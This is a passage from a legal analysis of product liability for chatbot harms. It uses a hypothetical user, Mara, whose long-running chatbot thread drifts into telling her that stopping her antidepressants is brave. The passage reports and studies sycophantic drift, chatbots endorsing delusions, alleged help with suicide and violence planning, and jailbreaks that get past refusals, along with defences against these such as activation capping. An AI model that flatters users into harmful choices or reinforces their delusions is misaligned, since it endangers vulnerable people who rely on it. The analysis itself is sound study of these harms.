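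OpenAI didn't publish the starting rates for these gains. An increase of 50 per cent could mean that safe responses rose from 20 to 30 per cent, or from 60 to 90. The starting rate can't have been above 67 per cent, because the increase would then have taken it past 100, so ChatGPT must have failed at least a third of the suicide and self-harm cases in this test before the update. OpenAI had reported reliability of over 95 per cent the previous October, but it used a different set of conversations, so the two results don't contradict each other. The difference shows how much such figures depend on the choice of test.

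The summaries seem to have little downside for ordinary users. In OpenAI's testing, people had no meaningful preference between everyday responses with the summaries and without them. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so harmful mistakes are still possible. If a summary wrongly recorded that a novelist was suicidal, ChatGPT might respond to her more cautiously in later chats. Some users will also object to the company keeping notes on their state of mind, even for a limited time.

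These measures might not have helped Mara, because they cover self-harm and harm to others, and a question about stopping antidepressants may count as neither. They also came more than a year after Adam Raine's death and ten months after Zane Shamblin's. In August 2025, OpenAI still described safer behaviour across several conversations as a subject of research. Plaintiffs can reply that ChatGPT's memory already carried personal details from one chat to the next, so the company had most of the technology and needed to apply it to warning signs.

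### Holding the model to its default character

Lu and colleagues, who found the direction in a model's internal activity that tracks how closely it keeps to its assistant character, also used that direction to limit drift. Their method, activation capping, takes a reading along the direction as the model writes. If the reading is below a set minimum, the software raises it to the minimum; otherwise it changes nothing. The software replaces the activity *h* with *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0), where *v* is the assistant direction, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the reading and τ is the minimum.

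Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60 per cent in two models, without lowering their scores on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. That figure comes from jailbreaks that told the model to play a harmful character, not from long conversations. To test capping against drift, the researchers replayed a few case studies. In one, the original model encouraged a simulated user to cut herself off from other people, while the capped model gently suggested that she talk to someone.

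The tests leave out some likely drawbacks. A user who wants help writing a convincing villain may get a blander one. The researchers also set the minimum near the typical reading for ordinary assistant replies, so the method would slightly change many harmless replies.

Capping is a weak alternative design for harm that occurred in 2025. The paper appeared in January 2026, and the researchers tested openly downloadable models that were not among the most advanced. They describe using capping in commercial products as an open challenge. Only a company with access to the model's internals can apply it, so if Mara's deployer reached the model through an API, she could blame only the developer for not using it.

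### Session limits and less memory

A session limit ends a thread after a set number of messages and makes the user start another. Such limits are trivial to build and predate all the current suits. In February 2023, Microsoft limited its new Bing chatbot to five exchanges per session after long chats had produced bizarre replies. Microsoft later relaxed the limit.

*Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) gives some evidence that removing the earlier conversation restores a model's normal behaviour. Shnaidman tested seven small models on two sets of factual questions, making 14 combinations. A simulated user repeatedly insisted on a wrong answer and then withdrew the claim. Telling the model to disregard the earlier pressure, or having the user admit the claim was wrong, fully restored normal behaviour in only two or three combinations. Deleting the conversation history did so in all 14,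 and replacing it with a neutral summary did so in 11.

A developer therefore can't rely on break reminders, or on a reset button that leaves the old messages in the model's input. ChatGPT was already showing break reminders during very long sessions by August 2025. A limit on conversation length is also somewhat less useful if a memory profile carries the old assumptions into the new thread. But Shnaidman's models were small and the questions had factual answers, so a fresh start may work less well when the user returns with the same distress.

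Session limits cut off people in distress and inconvenience everyone else. A novelist has to re-explain the plot of a half-finished book, and a student has to re-explain an assignment. Reducing the model's memory is similarly inconvenient and can also hide earlier warning signs from the model. A better design would keep facts that bear on safety and drop the model's accumulated agreement. Mara's new thread could start with a note that she takes antidepressants and is unhappy with them, but leave out the 200 messages against her doctor.

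### Referral to a person

A chatbot company can also pass a dangerous conversation to a person. In August 2025, OpenAI had staff review conversations in which users planned to harm others. It gave users at risk of self-harm a crisis line number but, to protect their privacy, did not refer them to the police. It introduced parental controls that autumn, after Adam Raine's death. By the following spring, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company could notify parents with linked accounts when its systems and reviewers detected possible acute distress in a teenager. It also promised to let adults name a trusted contact.

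OpenAI has not said how many injuries these measures prevent. Reviewing every case would be expensive. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Kirgis and colleagues cite a figure of 800 million weekly users that month, which implies about 1.2 million such users a week. If each case took ten minutes to review, the work would take 200,000 hours a week and require 5,000 full-time reviewers.

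False alarms would add to the reviewers' work. If a detector caught 90 per cent of those people and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of everyone else, it would flag 1.08 million people in danger and about 8 million who were not, so only about one alert in eight would be right. Strangers would read the private conversations of millions of people who were not in danger, and users who expected this might stop confiding in the chatbot. Human review is therefore easier to justify for a small group of the most serious cases than as a general answer to drift.

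Automatic referral to another model costs much less. In September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, announced in a post reproduced by Willison (2025) that OpenAI was testing a system that moved sensitive messages to a more careful model, one message at a time. But if the second model receives the whole thread, it may drift in the same way. The latest models may need referral less often. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in serious cases where the danger comes from the broader context.

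### Weighing the costs in Mara's case

Mara's lawyers should probably propose a narrower design than any of these, in which software recognises questions about stopping medication and sends each one to a fresh copy of the model, without the earlier conversation.

To compare its benefits with its costs, suppose that in one year:

- users ask such questions 100,000 times at the end of very long threads
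- the fresh copy reduces dangerous answers from 60 per cent to 1 per cent
- one dangerous answer in 1,000 puts someone in hospital, with harm worth $50,000
- checking every message for such questions costs $500,000
- the software wrongly diverts a million harmless messages, at a cost to users of 50 cents each
- the missing context makes each of the 100,000 correct diversions less useful, at a cost of $2 each.

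The design would prevent 59,000 dangerous answers and 59 hospital stays, a benefit worth $2.95 million. It would cost $1.2 million: $500,000 for checking, $500,000 for wrong diversions and $200,000 for lost context. On these figures, the developer should have adopted it. Ending every thread at 50 messages might prevent the same injuries, but if it cost each of two million users $5 in inconvenience, the total would be $10 million. A jury could reasonably reject the 50-message limit and still find the chatbot's existing design defective because it lacked the fresh copy.

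The result depends most on how often a dangerous answer leads to an injury. The fresh copy is worthwhile only if at least about one dangerous answer in 2,500 puts someone in hospital. People outside the company probably don't know that rate, and the company may not either, so the verdict may depend on which side has the burden of proof. If even one of the 59 patients would have died, the case for the fresh copy becomes much stronger.

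The developer's best practical objection is that Mara could return to her old thread at message 391 and ask whether the advice really applied to her. To address this, the lawyers' proposal would also have to require that follow-up questions on the same subject go to the fresh copy.

### Whether jurors may hear about a later fix

If Mara's developer added the fresh copy a month after her injury, her lawyers would want the jury to know. *Ault v. International Harvester* allows this in California for strict liability claims. The plaintiff, who was injured when a Scout off-road vehicle crashed, blamed its aluminium gearbox, and the jury heard that the company had later switched to malleable iron. California's Evidence Code bars such evidence only as proof of "negligence or culpable conduct", and the court held that strict liability involves neither.

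The usual reason for excluding such evidence is that companies might otherwise delay repairs for fear of helping the plaintiff. The court thought this unrealistic for a mass manufacturer, which would face many more injuries and lawsuits if it left the defect in place. That reasoning applies at least as well to the maker of a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

Even when a claim arises under California law, federal courts generally apply the stricter Rule 407, which also excludes evidence of later fixes from design and warning claims. A California judge could still tell jurors to ignore the fix when they consider negligence, or exclude the evidence if it seemed more likely to prejudice than inform them.

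The federal rule covers only measures taken after the injury, so an update in week six of Mara's conversation would be admissible even though it came after she signed up. The rule's exception for disputed feasibility may help her less, because a careful developer will avoid the dispute. In *Gauthier v. AMF* (1986), the manufacturer of a snow thrower admitted that it could have added safety devices and argued only that they weren't worth the trade-offs. The federal appeals court for the western states held that feasibility was not in dispute, so the jury should not have heard about the later devices. Mara's developer could likewise admit that a fresh copy was possible and argue only that it would have annoyed users and lost context.

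Many federal courts also distinguish a repair from an investigation of what went wrong. On that view, a federal judge might admit OpenAI's August 2025 acknowledgement that its safeguards can degrade, but exclude the parts of the statement that announce improvements.

Even when jurors hear about a fix, it doesn't by itself prove that the company could have made it earlier. OpenAI can say that it needed the intervening year to learn how to produce the safety summaries of May 2026. It would have a harder time saying that about a session limit, or about sending one question to a fresh copy of a model it was already running.

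## Proving causation and dividing responsibility when harm takes months

Even if jurors think the developer should have sent Mara's question to a fresh copy of the model, they can't award her anything unless she proves that the missing safeguard hurt her. Lawyers in drug and chemical injury cases divide that proof into two parts: whether the product can cause this kind of injury in anyone (general causation) and whether it did so in the plaintiff (specific causation).

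Mara can easily prove general causation. Doctors already know that stopping an antidepressant suddenly can bring on a crisis, and she needs no study to show that people sometimes act on advice. A plaintiff who says that a chatbot made him delusional or suicidal by agreeing with him for months has a much harder task, because he claims that the conversation itself made him ill. He needs an expert who can support that claim with sound science, and a judge may exclude an expert who can't.

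### What researchers know about long use

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran the best-known trial. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk with GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it at the end of the trial, even after the researchers adjusted for differences at the start.

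This doesn't prove that heavy use causes loneliness, because the participants chose how long to talk, and someone having a bad month may talk for longer. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. Average use was about five minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged only 28. The paper may help plaintiffs more by showing that OpenAI knew by March 2025 that heavy use and dependence tend to go together, since four of its authors worked there.

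*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing a product design. The researchers altered a model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to eager for friendship. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The friendlier versions left people sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on a 100-point scale, and keener to seek AI companionship in future. For every 23 people given a friendly version instead of a cold one, one additional person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency. When the conversations also covered emotional subjects, the figure was one in 11.

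Because the researchers assigned each person's version, a plaintiff can cite these results as proof that a design choice causes attachment. But attachment isn't an injury, and friendliness had no discernible effect on depression, anxiety or loneliness. Defendants can also cite a 21-day trial with 183 people, summarised in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). Compared with word games, daily chats with an AI companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, and they were less habit-forming.

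None of these trials lasted much longer than four weeks, and no ethics board would let one continue until a participant had a breakdown, so researchers have to study longer periods by observing people's ordinary use. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. Those who stayed more deeply engaged reported lower well-being, mainly because they spent less time with other people in person. But the link was small, and the second survey measured well-being and time with people at the same moment, so people who already felt worse may have withdrawn from their friends and turned to the chatbot.

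Larger surveys have the same weakness. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* surveyed 20,847 people and found that daily users of generative AI had 30 per cent greater odds of at least moderate depression. *Beyond Frequency*, a study of Chinese university students, found no association between depressive symptoms and how often students used AI. Students who used it for companionship had slightly more symptoms, and those who used it to search for information had slightly fewer.

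Suppose the American figure was entirely causal. If 100 people in some group would have been depressed without AI, about 130 would be depressed with it, treating odds as roughly equal to risk. AI would have caused 30 of the 130 cases, or 23 per cent. A plaintiff has to show that the product more likely than not caused her injury, so some courts look for a doubling of the risk. The federal appeals court for the western states applied that rule under California law in 1995, when it reconsidered *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, a case brought by families who blamed a morning-sickness drug for birth defects. A 30 per cent increase doesn't meet that rule, so a chatbot plaintiff would also need evidence about her own case.

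Clinical evidence is even thinner. Researchers in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots and found 38 patients whose use seemed to have made them worse, most often by strengthening delusions. According to Aarhus University's *New research*, the study doesn't document a direct causal relationship, and other patients used chatbots in ways that may have helped them. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of the psychiatric literature, concludes that the reports so far can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose doctors considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors but not the primary cause.

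*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm, and found signs of sycophancy in more than 80 per cent of the chatbots' messages. Because the study included only people who reported harm, this figure can't show how often sycophancy leads to harm.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used similar logs, with 390,447 messages from 19 users, to examine who was influencing whom. Taking the chatbot's earlier messages into account, as well as the user's own, greatly improved predictions of the user's next delusional message. Users had a strong but brief influence on the chatbot, while the chatbot's influence on users was weaker at first but lasted longer. The largest accumulated effect was the chatbot's influence on itself. On average, its earlier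 messages roughly tripled the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion.

That is the best evidence so far against the defence that a chatbot merely echoes a person who was already becoming ill. It is not proof, because something outside the chat log, such as a week without sleep, could influence what both the person and the chatbot write. An expert who testified that long chatbot use causes psychosis would go well beyond these studies. It would be safer to testify that a chatbot which keeps agreeing can strengthen a delusion that someone has begun to form, and this narrower claim fits most of the pending suits.

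### Whether it happened to Mara

Mara's chat log is unusually good evidence of specific causation. She asked about stopping her pills at message 19, got the safe answer, and kept taking them for ten weeks. She stopped on the night she got the dangerous answer. The developer can argue that she had grown unhappier with her doctor over those weeks and might have stopped anyway, but its chatbot was agreeing with her complaints throughout.

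Her experts' hypothetical test also helps her prove causation. In it, the chatbot gives dangerous answers 60 per cent of the time in her thread and 1 per cent of the time in a new chat, so the earlier conversation accounts for 59 of every 60 dangerous answers in her thread. A doctor would then have to testify that stopping the pills probably brought on the crisis, and that her depression wouldn't have put her in hospital that week anyway.

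Real figures will usually be less helpful to a plaintiff. In *DelusionEval*, 350 more messages of history raised the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm from 30.0 to 41.1 per cent. The extra length therefore accounts for about 27 per cent of the failures at the end of a long conversation, well under half. A plaintiff with a log of such a conversation shouldn't rely on drift alone. She can argue that the design was defective at any length and that the long conversation made a bad tendency worse.

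### Asbestos and the idea of a dose

Some plaintiffs won't be able to point to any message like message 390. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article on assessing chatbot safety, argues that the risk to mental health develops over days or weeks and rarely appears at a single tipping point. Courts have dealt with a similar problem in asbestos cases, where a worker may have breathed fibres from dozens of products over decades and no doctor can say which fibres started the tumour.

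The leading California case is *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997). Charles Rutherford, who had smoked, worked at a naval shipyard for about forty years and died of lung cancer. Jurors assigned 1.2 per cent of the fault to Owens-Illinois, one of many companies whose asbestos products reached the yard. The trial judge had told them that once the family proved exposure to the company's product, the company had to prove that its product was not a cause. The Supreme Court of California held that this instruction was wrong because the burden of proof stays with the plaintiff, but it let the award stand.

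The court then eased the plaintiff's burden of proof. He must show that he was exposed to the defendant's product and that, in reasonable medical probability, the exposure was a substantial factor in the total dose he inhaled, and therefore in his risk of cancer. He does not have to prove that the defendant's fibres were the ones that caused the tumour. Jurors can consider how long, how often and how intensely he was exposed, and what else might have made him ill.

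A chatbot plaintiff could adapt this rule by treating the conversation as a series of exposures. She would have to show that the one-sided replies together contributed substantially to her harm, but not which message caused it. The rule would also help someone who had confided in two companies' chatbots and couldn't separate their effects.

But messages are hard to treat as doses. Asbestos fibres stay in the lungs and each one adds to the risk, while messages can cancel each other out. Message 20, for example, made Mara safer. A stronger dose isn't always worse, either. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the moderately friendly version produced the most attachment, and people resisted the friendliest one. Mehta and colleagues estimate that a single chatbot message loses half its direct influence on the user before the user has written one more message. The influence lasted in their logs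 because delusional messages came so close together that each one arrived before the last had worn off.

A count of messages would therefore be of almost no use to a jury. An expert should instead describe the pattern, including how long the replies had been one-sided, how often the user returned, how strongly the chatbot agreed, and who else was talking to her. *Rutherford* also doesn't help a plaintiff prove that chatbots can cause this kind of harm. The court could relax the proof about individual fibres because everyone accepted that asbestos causes cancer, and nothing comparable is settled for chatbots. In California the plaintiff still has to prove that general link, while the EU's new product liability directive lets courts presume causation in some cases.

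### The K.G.M. verdict

Jurors have already decided one case about psychological harm that built up over years of using software. K.G.M., known in the press as Kaley, began watching YouTube at 6. She joined Instagram at 9 according to Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026), or at 11 according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). She said features such as autoplay, endless scrolling and constant notifications made her use the apps compulsively, and that this worsened her depression and her distress about her body. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. Hers was the first of thousands of coordinated cases in Los Angeles to reach a jury.

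Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, blamed her childhood. They pointed to records of abuse at home and a father who left when she was 3, and stressed that her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor in her problems. The jurors had to decide whether the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in her illness, not whether the companies had created it.

On 25 March 2026, the ninth day of deliberations, the jurors found against Meta and Google by 10 votes to 2. They voted 9 to 3, the narrowest majority California allows in a civil case, to set compensatory damages at $3 million and assign 70 per cent to Meta and 30 per cent to Google. They also found that the companies had acted with malice, and added $3 million in punitive damages in the same proportions. Meta's total is $4.2 million and Google's is $1.8 million.

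The verdict rested on negligence and failure to warn. Judge Carolyn Kuhl had rejected the strict liability claims in 2023, so the jurors never decided whether Instagram or YouTube was a defective product, and lawyers shouldn't cite the case as if they had. In June, Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reported on 15 July that both companies had filed notices of appeal in the previous week or so and would set out their arguments later. Appeals in California often take more than a year, so the verdict could still be reversed well into 2027.

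Still, the verdict shows that jurors will accept a claim of slow psychological injury with several causes, even when the defence can point to a painful childhood and a therapist who never recorded the product as a factor. Chatbot plaintiffs may find causation easier to prove. Kaley could not show the jury every video she had watched and what it did to her, but Mara's log records every word she and the chatbot exchanged. A log can also hurt a plaintiff, because the defence will read out the chatbot's safe replies.

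### Suicide, earlier illness and broken terms

When a user has died by suicide, the company can argue that his own act was a new and independent cause. Older California law gives this argument some support. Under *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a person who negligently harms someone isn't responsible for a later suicide if the victim understood what he was doing and could have stopped himself. The plaintiff has to show that the negligence caused an impulse the victim could not control, which is hard when the chat log contains weeks of calm planning.

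Families can reply that the suicide was not an independent act if the chatbot encouraged it. They can also cite section 449 of the Restatement (Second), under which a person's act doesn't excuse the defendant if the likelihood of that act made the defendant's conduct negligent. For example, a psychiatric ward that leaves a dangerous door unlocked can't blame the patient who goes through it. OpenAI would have difficulty calling a suicide unforeseeable because it has published an estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal intent. Judges will probably find section 449 more persuasive when a chatbot took part in the planning than when it only failed to detect warning signs.

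Earlier illness doesn't by itself excuse a defendant, who has to take the injured person as he is, even if someone healthier would have come to no harm. But it limits the damages. If Mara would have missed two months of work through depression anyway, the companies don't owe her for those two months. Earlier illness can also defeat causation altogether if the evidence shows that the same crisis would have happened without the chatbot.

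Companies can also argue that the user broke their terms of use. In *OpenAI says ChatGPT not to blame for teen's death by suicide*, Metz reports that the Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, complained that OpenAI was accusing Adam of breaking its terms "by engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act". Breaking a contract isn't the same as misusing a product. Misuse is a defence only if it was unforeseeable, and a company that bans discussion of self-harm has plainly foreseen it. The terms may still affect how fault is divided if the user knew the rule and worked to get around the safeguard behind it, though they should count for less when the user was 16.

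OpenAI's main answer in *Raine* concerns the facts. In its November 2025 filing, it said that Adam had told ChatGPT he had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he used it, and that he had repeatedly asked people close to him for help and felt ignored. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. The strongest form of this argument is that a safer chatbot would not have saved him, because if a hundred referrals made no difference, one more probably wouldn't have either.

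The argument works only if the safer design is a chatbot that makes more referrals. The Raines object to the replies that allegedly helped their son plan his suicide, and a hundred referrals don't show that those replies did no harm. Their lawyers also put his use at more than 300 chats a day by April 2025, so a hundred referrals over seven months could be a small part of what he read. If most of the referrals came in the autumn, they are evidence of drift. If ChatGPT was still making them regularly in the last week of his life, OpenAI has a better case that its safeguards held and that Adam chose to disregard them.

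### Victims who never used the chatbot

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut on 5 August 2025, after hundreds of hours with GPT-4o. Each estate has sued OpenAI, and no court has tested their allegations. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), the complaints allege that the chatbot reinforced Soelberg's belief that family and friends were watching him and trying to kill him, and that its sycophancy and memory deepened his psychosis.

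The two deaths came from the same conversation but raise different questions of cause, so one estate could win and the other lose. When Judge Seeborg refused in April 2026 to halt the suit by Soelberg's estate, he wrote that whether ChatGPT encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death was "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it caused her son's suicide, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. He made a similar point about warnings, because a company might know that its product can lead users to hurt themselves without knowing that it can lead them to hurt others.

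Adams's estate has the more sympathetic claim. She wrote none of the messages, agreed to no terms and had no chance to read a warning, so nobody can assign her any fault. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), the Supreme Court of California extended strict liability to bystanders for much the same reason, since they can't inspect a product or decide not to buy it. But her estate has to explain why OpenAI should be liable for a killing her son committed. A crime is more likely than a suicide to count as a superseding cause. Law360 reports that OpenAI has argued, in a suit over the Florida State University shooting, that it could not have known what the gunman planned.

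Much will depend on what the company could see. Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), the complaint by the stalking victim whose suit raised the question of warning third parties, alleges that an automated system deactivated her ex-boyfriend's account in August 2025 for activity related to "Mass Casualty Weapons". A member of the safety team allegedly reviewed the account the next day and decided the deactivation had been a mistake. Doe reported him to OpenAI in November, and police arrested him in January 2026. If that is true, OpenAI can't make the argument it made about the Florida gunman. *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), which required a therapist to take reasonable steps to protect a woman a patient had threatened, would be a natural comparison, though no court seems to have extended it to a chatbot company.

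Doe's complaint also shows a practical problem for victims like her: they don't have the chat log. Her lawyers had to work from the reports and emails the man sent her. One of his emails describes something like drift. He wrote that ChatGPT used to tell him he was "metabolically broken", but after thousands of hours it recognised his findings and rated him "a level 10 in sanity". More such suits are coming, and Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* covers one in which ChatGPT allegedly fuelled a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then helped her plan to kill him.

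Even if Adams's estate wins, it may collect only part of its damages from OpenAI. Under a 1986 California statute, each defendant pays only its own share of non-economic damages, such as those for pain or the loss of a relative's companionship. If California law governs and jurors assign 70 per cent of the fault to Soelberg, OpenAI would owe 30 per cent of those damages, and Adams's estate would have to seek the rest from Soelberg's estate. OpenAI therefore has a reason to emphasise Soelberg's fault even if it loses on causation.

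### Dividing the fault for Mara's injury

California has used comparative fault since *Li v. Yellow Cab* (1975), and its Supreme Court extended the rule to strict liability in *Daly v. General Motors* (1978). Jurors assign percentages that add up to 100, without a formula. The shares below are guesses about what reasonable jurors might assign, and the changes from row to row matter more than the exact numbers.

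| Facts | Developer | Deployer | Mara |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described so far | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| The developer gave the deployer real figures on drift and a 50-message limit, which the deployer ignored | 15% | 65% | 20% |
| The deployer had instructed the model never to contradict a user | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| A clear alert at message 389 told Mara to ask in a new chat, and she dismissed it | 35% | 20% | 45% |
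| Mara was 15 | 55% | 35% | 10% |
| Mara used a jailbreak to get past a refusal | 20% | 10% | 70% |

The developer starts with the largest share because it trained the model to agree and tested it on single questions. The deployer chose the endless thread and wrote the vague notice. Mara's 20 per cent is for tapping past that notice and stopping her pills without telling her doctor. Her lawyers would attack the second reason, because the chatbot told her in message 390 that she didn't need to tell anyone. A company can hardly blame a user in full for following its own chatbot's advice. If jurors agreed, her share might fall to 5 or 10 per cent.

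The user's depression shouldn't affect how responsibility is divided, since being ill isn't careless, but it should count when damages are calculated. If her sister had begged her to see a doctor the day before, the user's share of responsibility would rise somewhat, unless the log showed that the chatbot had talked her out of listening. If her prescribing psychiatrist had ignored an alert, the psychiatrist would bear some of the responsibility, and everyone else's share would fall.

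The jailbreak row is the least certain. If Mara had tricked the chatbot in a way nobody could have foreseen, and the trick alone had caused the injury, the misuse defence would defeat her strict liability claim. But jailbreaks are common and developers test for them, so a jury would more likely reduce her award than deny it. Writing "just tell me, I've already decided" after a refusal isn't a jailbreak, though a defence lawyer may argue that it is.

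The choice between negligence and strict liability affects how much of the award she can collect. Suppose her damages are $100,000 for hospital bills and lost wages and $300,000 for suffering. With 20 per cent of the fault, she should receive $320,000. Now suppose the deployer is bankrupt. If she wins only in negligence, the developer owes all $80,000 of her remaining economic losses but only its own 50 per cent share of the $300,000 for suffering. She collects $230,000 and loses the deployer's $90,000 share. If she wins in strict liability, *Wimberly v. Derby Cycle* (1997) should help her. In that case, a California appeals court held that companies in the same chain of distribution can't divide non-economic damages among themselves when a single defective product caused the injury. The developer would then owe her the full $320,000 and would have to seek the deployer's share from the bankrupt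 company.

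## Statutes that settle part of the question in Europe and the United States

Much of the uncertainty in Mara's case comes from judges having to apply rules developed for lathes and asbestos to a chatbot. Legislatures can remove some of it, and the European Union has gone furthest. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product and makes a company that can still update its software liable for defects that arise after release. The EU's 27 member states must write these rules into their own laws by 9 December 2026. American statutes deal with narrower points.

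To compare the two systems, suppose that Mara lives in Germany and that the developer and deployer launch their model and app there in January 2027. Everything else in her case stays the same.

### Software, information and psychological injury

Article 4 of the directive includes software in its definition of a product. The recitals, which are explanatory paragraphs before the articles, apply this to software whether it runs on the user's device or on a company's servers, and treat the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. The companies therefore couldn't escape strict liability by calling the chatbot a service, as Character Technologies tried in Florida.

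They could still argue that words hurt Mara, because the recitals exclude information, such as the content of an e-book, from product liability. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result under the previous directive, from 1985. In *VI v. Krone* (2021), a columnist in an Austrian newspaper recommended applying grated horseradish for rheumatic pain for two to five hours, when the correct time was two to five minutes. A reader left it on for about three hours and had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

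Mara could answer that the companies' software composed message 390, whereas newsprint plays no part in composing a column. The recitals describe software as able to cause damage "through its execution", and a chatbot generates replies when it runs. She seems to have the better argument, but the Court of Justice will probably have to decide the question.

Article 6 covers death and personal injury, including "medically recognised damage to psychological health". The recitals require medical certification and an effect on the person's general health. Mara's crisis would qualify, and so would a psychosis that a psychiatrist had diagnosed. Loneliness or attachment to a chatbot probably wouldn't, and those are most of what researchers have measured in trials of long use. The directive also doesn't cover purely financial loss, so a man who spent his savings on an imaginary discovery that a chatbot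 had praised for months couldn't recover the money under it.

### What counts as a defect

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. California's consumer expectations test is similar, but under *Soule* a court must first ask whether ordinary people can form such expectations at all. Article 7 skips that step and asks what the public is entitled to expect, so a developer gains little by showing that few people have sent 200 messages in one thread. Courts may still compare designs, as Germany's Federal Court of Justice did in a 2009 airbag case when it asked what safer design was technically possible and what it would have cost.

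The recitals largely settle the dispute about warnings by stating that a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. Neither the notice Mara tapped past nor a better one would make up for a chatbot's failure to stay careful when it reasonably could have.

Article 7 also directs courts to consider a product's ability to "continue to learn or acquire new features" after release. This provision fits drift only partly. Mara's model didn't learn in the usual sense, because its weights never changed, though a memory profile comes closer to learning. The difference may not matter much, because courts must consider all the circumstances, and under the recitals a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour.

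### Defects that arise while the maker keeps control

A European manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after it put the product on the market. Article 11 removes that defence when the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. A company has control as long as it can supply updates. Mara's developer could replace its model overnight, so it couldn't use the defence that the model was safe in January and became dangerous only in March.

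This change resolves most of the American difficulty over the time of sale. *Next Generation EU Product Liability* (Wagner, 2024) describes it as loosening the old rule that courts judge a product strictly as of its release. The change would also help if the developer had replaced the model in week six, because the developer would still be responsible for a defect that came from the update.

A manufacturer can still escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available while the manufacturer controlled the product. After OpenAI's statement of August 2025 and the studies that followed, a developer that launched in 2027 could hardly argue that nobody could have discovered the danger.

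Article 7 gives developers some protection when they improve a product, because a court can't find a chatbot defective solely because a better version came out later. If the developer added the fresh copy for medication questions a month after Mara's injury, she would need other evidence that the chatbot had been unsafe.

### Evidence and presumptions

European courts have traditionally given plaintiffs much less access to a company's documents than American courts have. Under Article 9, a claimant who has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and must be able to protect trade secrets. According to the recitals, the defendant may have to create new documents by compiling or classifying what it holds. Mara could therefore ask for the developer's rate of dangerous medication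 answers at different conversation lengths, even if nobody had compiled those figures. It is less clear whether she could make the developer run new tests.

The court presumes that the product was defective if the developer refuses to disclose relevant evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. Mara could call message 390 an obvious malfunction, since it told a patient that stopping her medication was brave. The developer would answer that the software worked normally because it produced a fluent reply, and that only the reply's content was wrong.

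Once a plaintiff has proved a defect, the court also presumes that it caused the injury if the injury is of a kind that such a defect typically causes. Under the recitals, courts should judge what is typical mainly from similar cases. Few such cases exist for chatbots, so a plaintiff who says that months of a chatbot agreeing with him made him delusional will find the presumption harder to use.

He could turn to a broader presumption in Article 10. If technical or scientific complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its causal link to the harm, he has to show only that the defect or link is likely. The recitals mention machine learning as a source of such difficulty, and he wouldn't have to explain how the model works. This could help him a great deal in Germany, where a judge ordinarily has to be personally convinced of a fact, but it would help less in a country where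 plaintiffs already have to show only that a fact is more likely than not.

The directive doesn't define "likely". If it still means more than an even chance, the American survey on daily AI use and depression would not be enough here either. The defendant can also rebut every presumption. Business groups are still worried, and Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that one of them has asked the European Commission for guidance on how courts should apply the presumptions.

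### Dividing the bill in Germany

Mara could sue the deployer as the app's manufacturer and the developer as the manufacturer of a component. If both are liable, she can collect the whole award from either, even if the other is bankrupt, much as *Wimberly* should allow in California. An American developer couldn't avoid the claim by having no European office, because she could also sue the importer or the developer's authorised representative in the EU.

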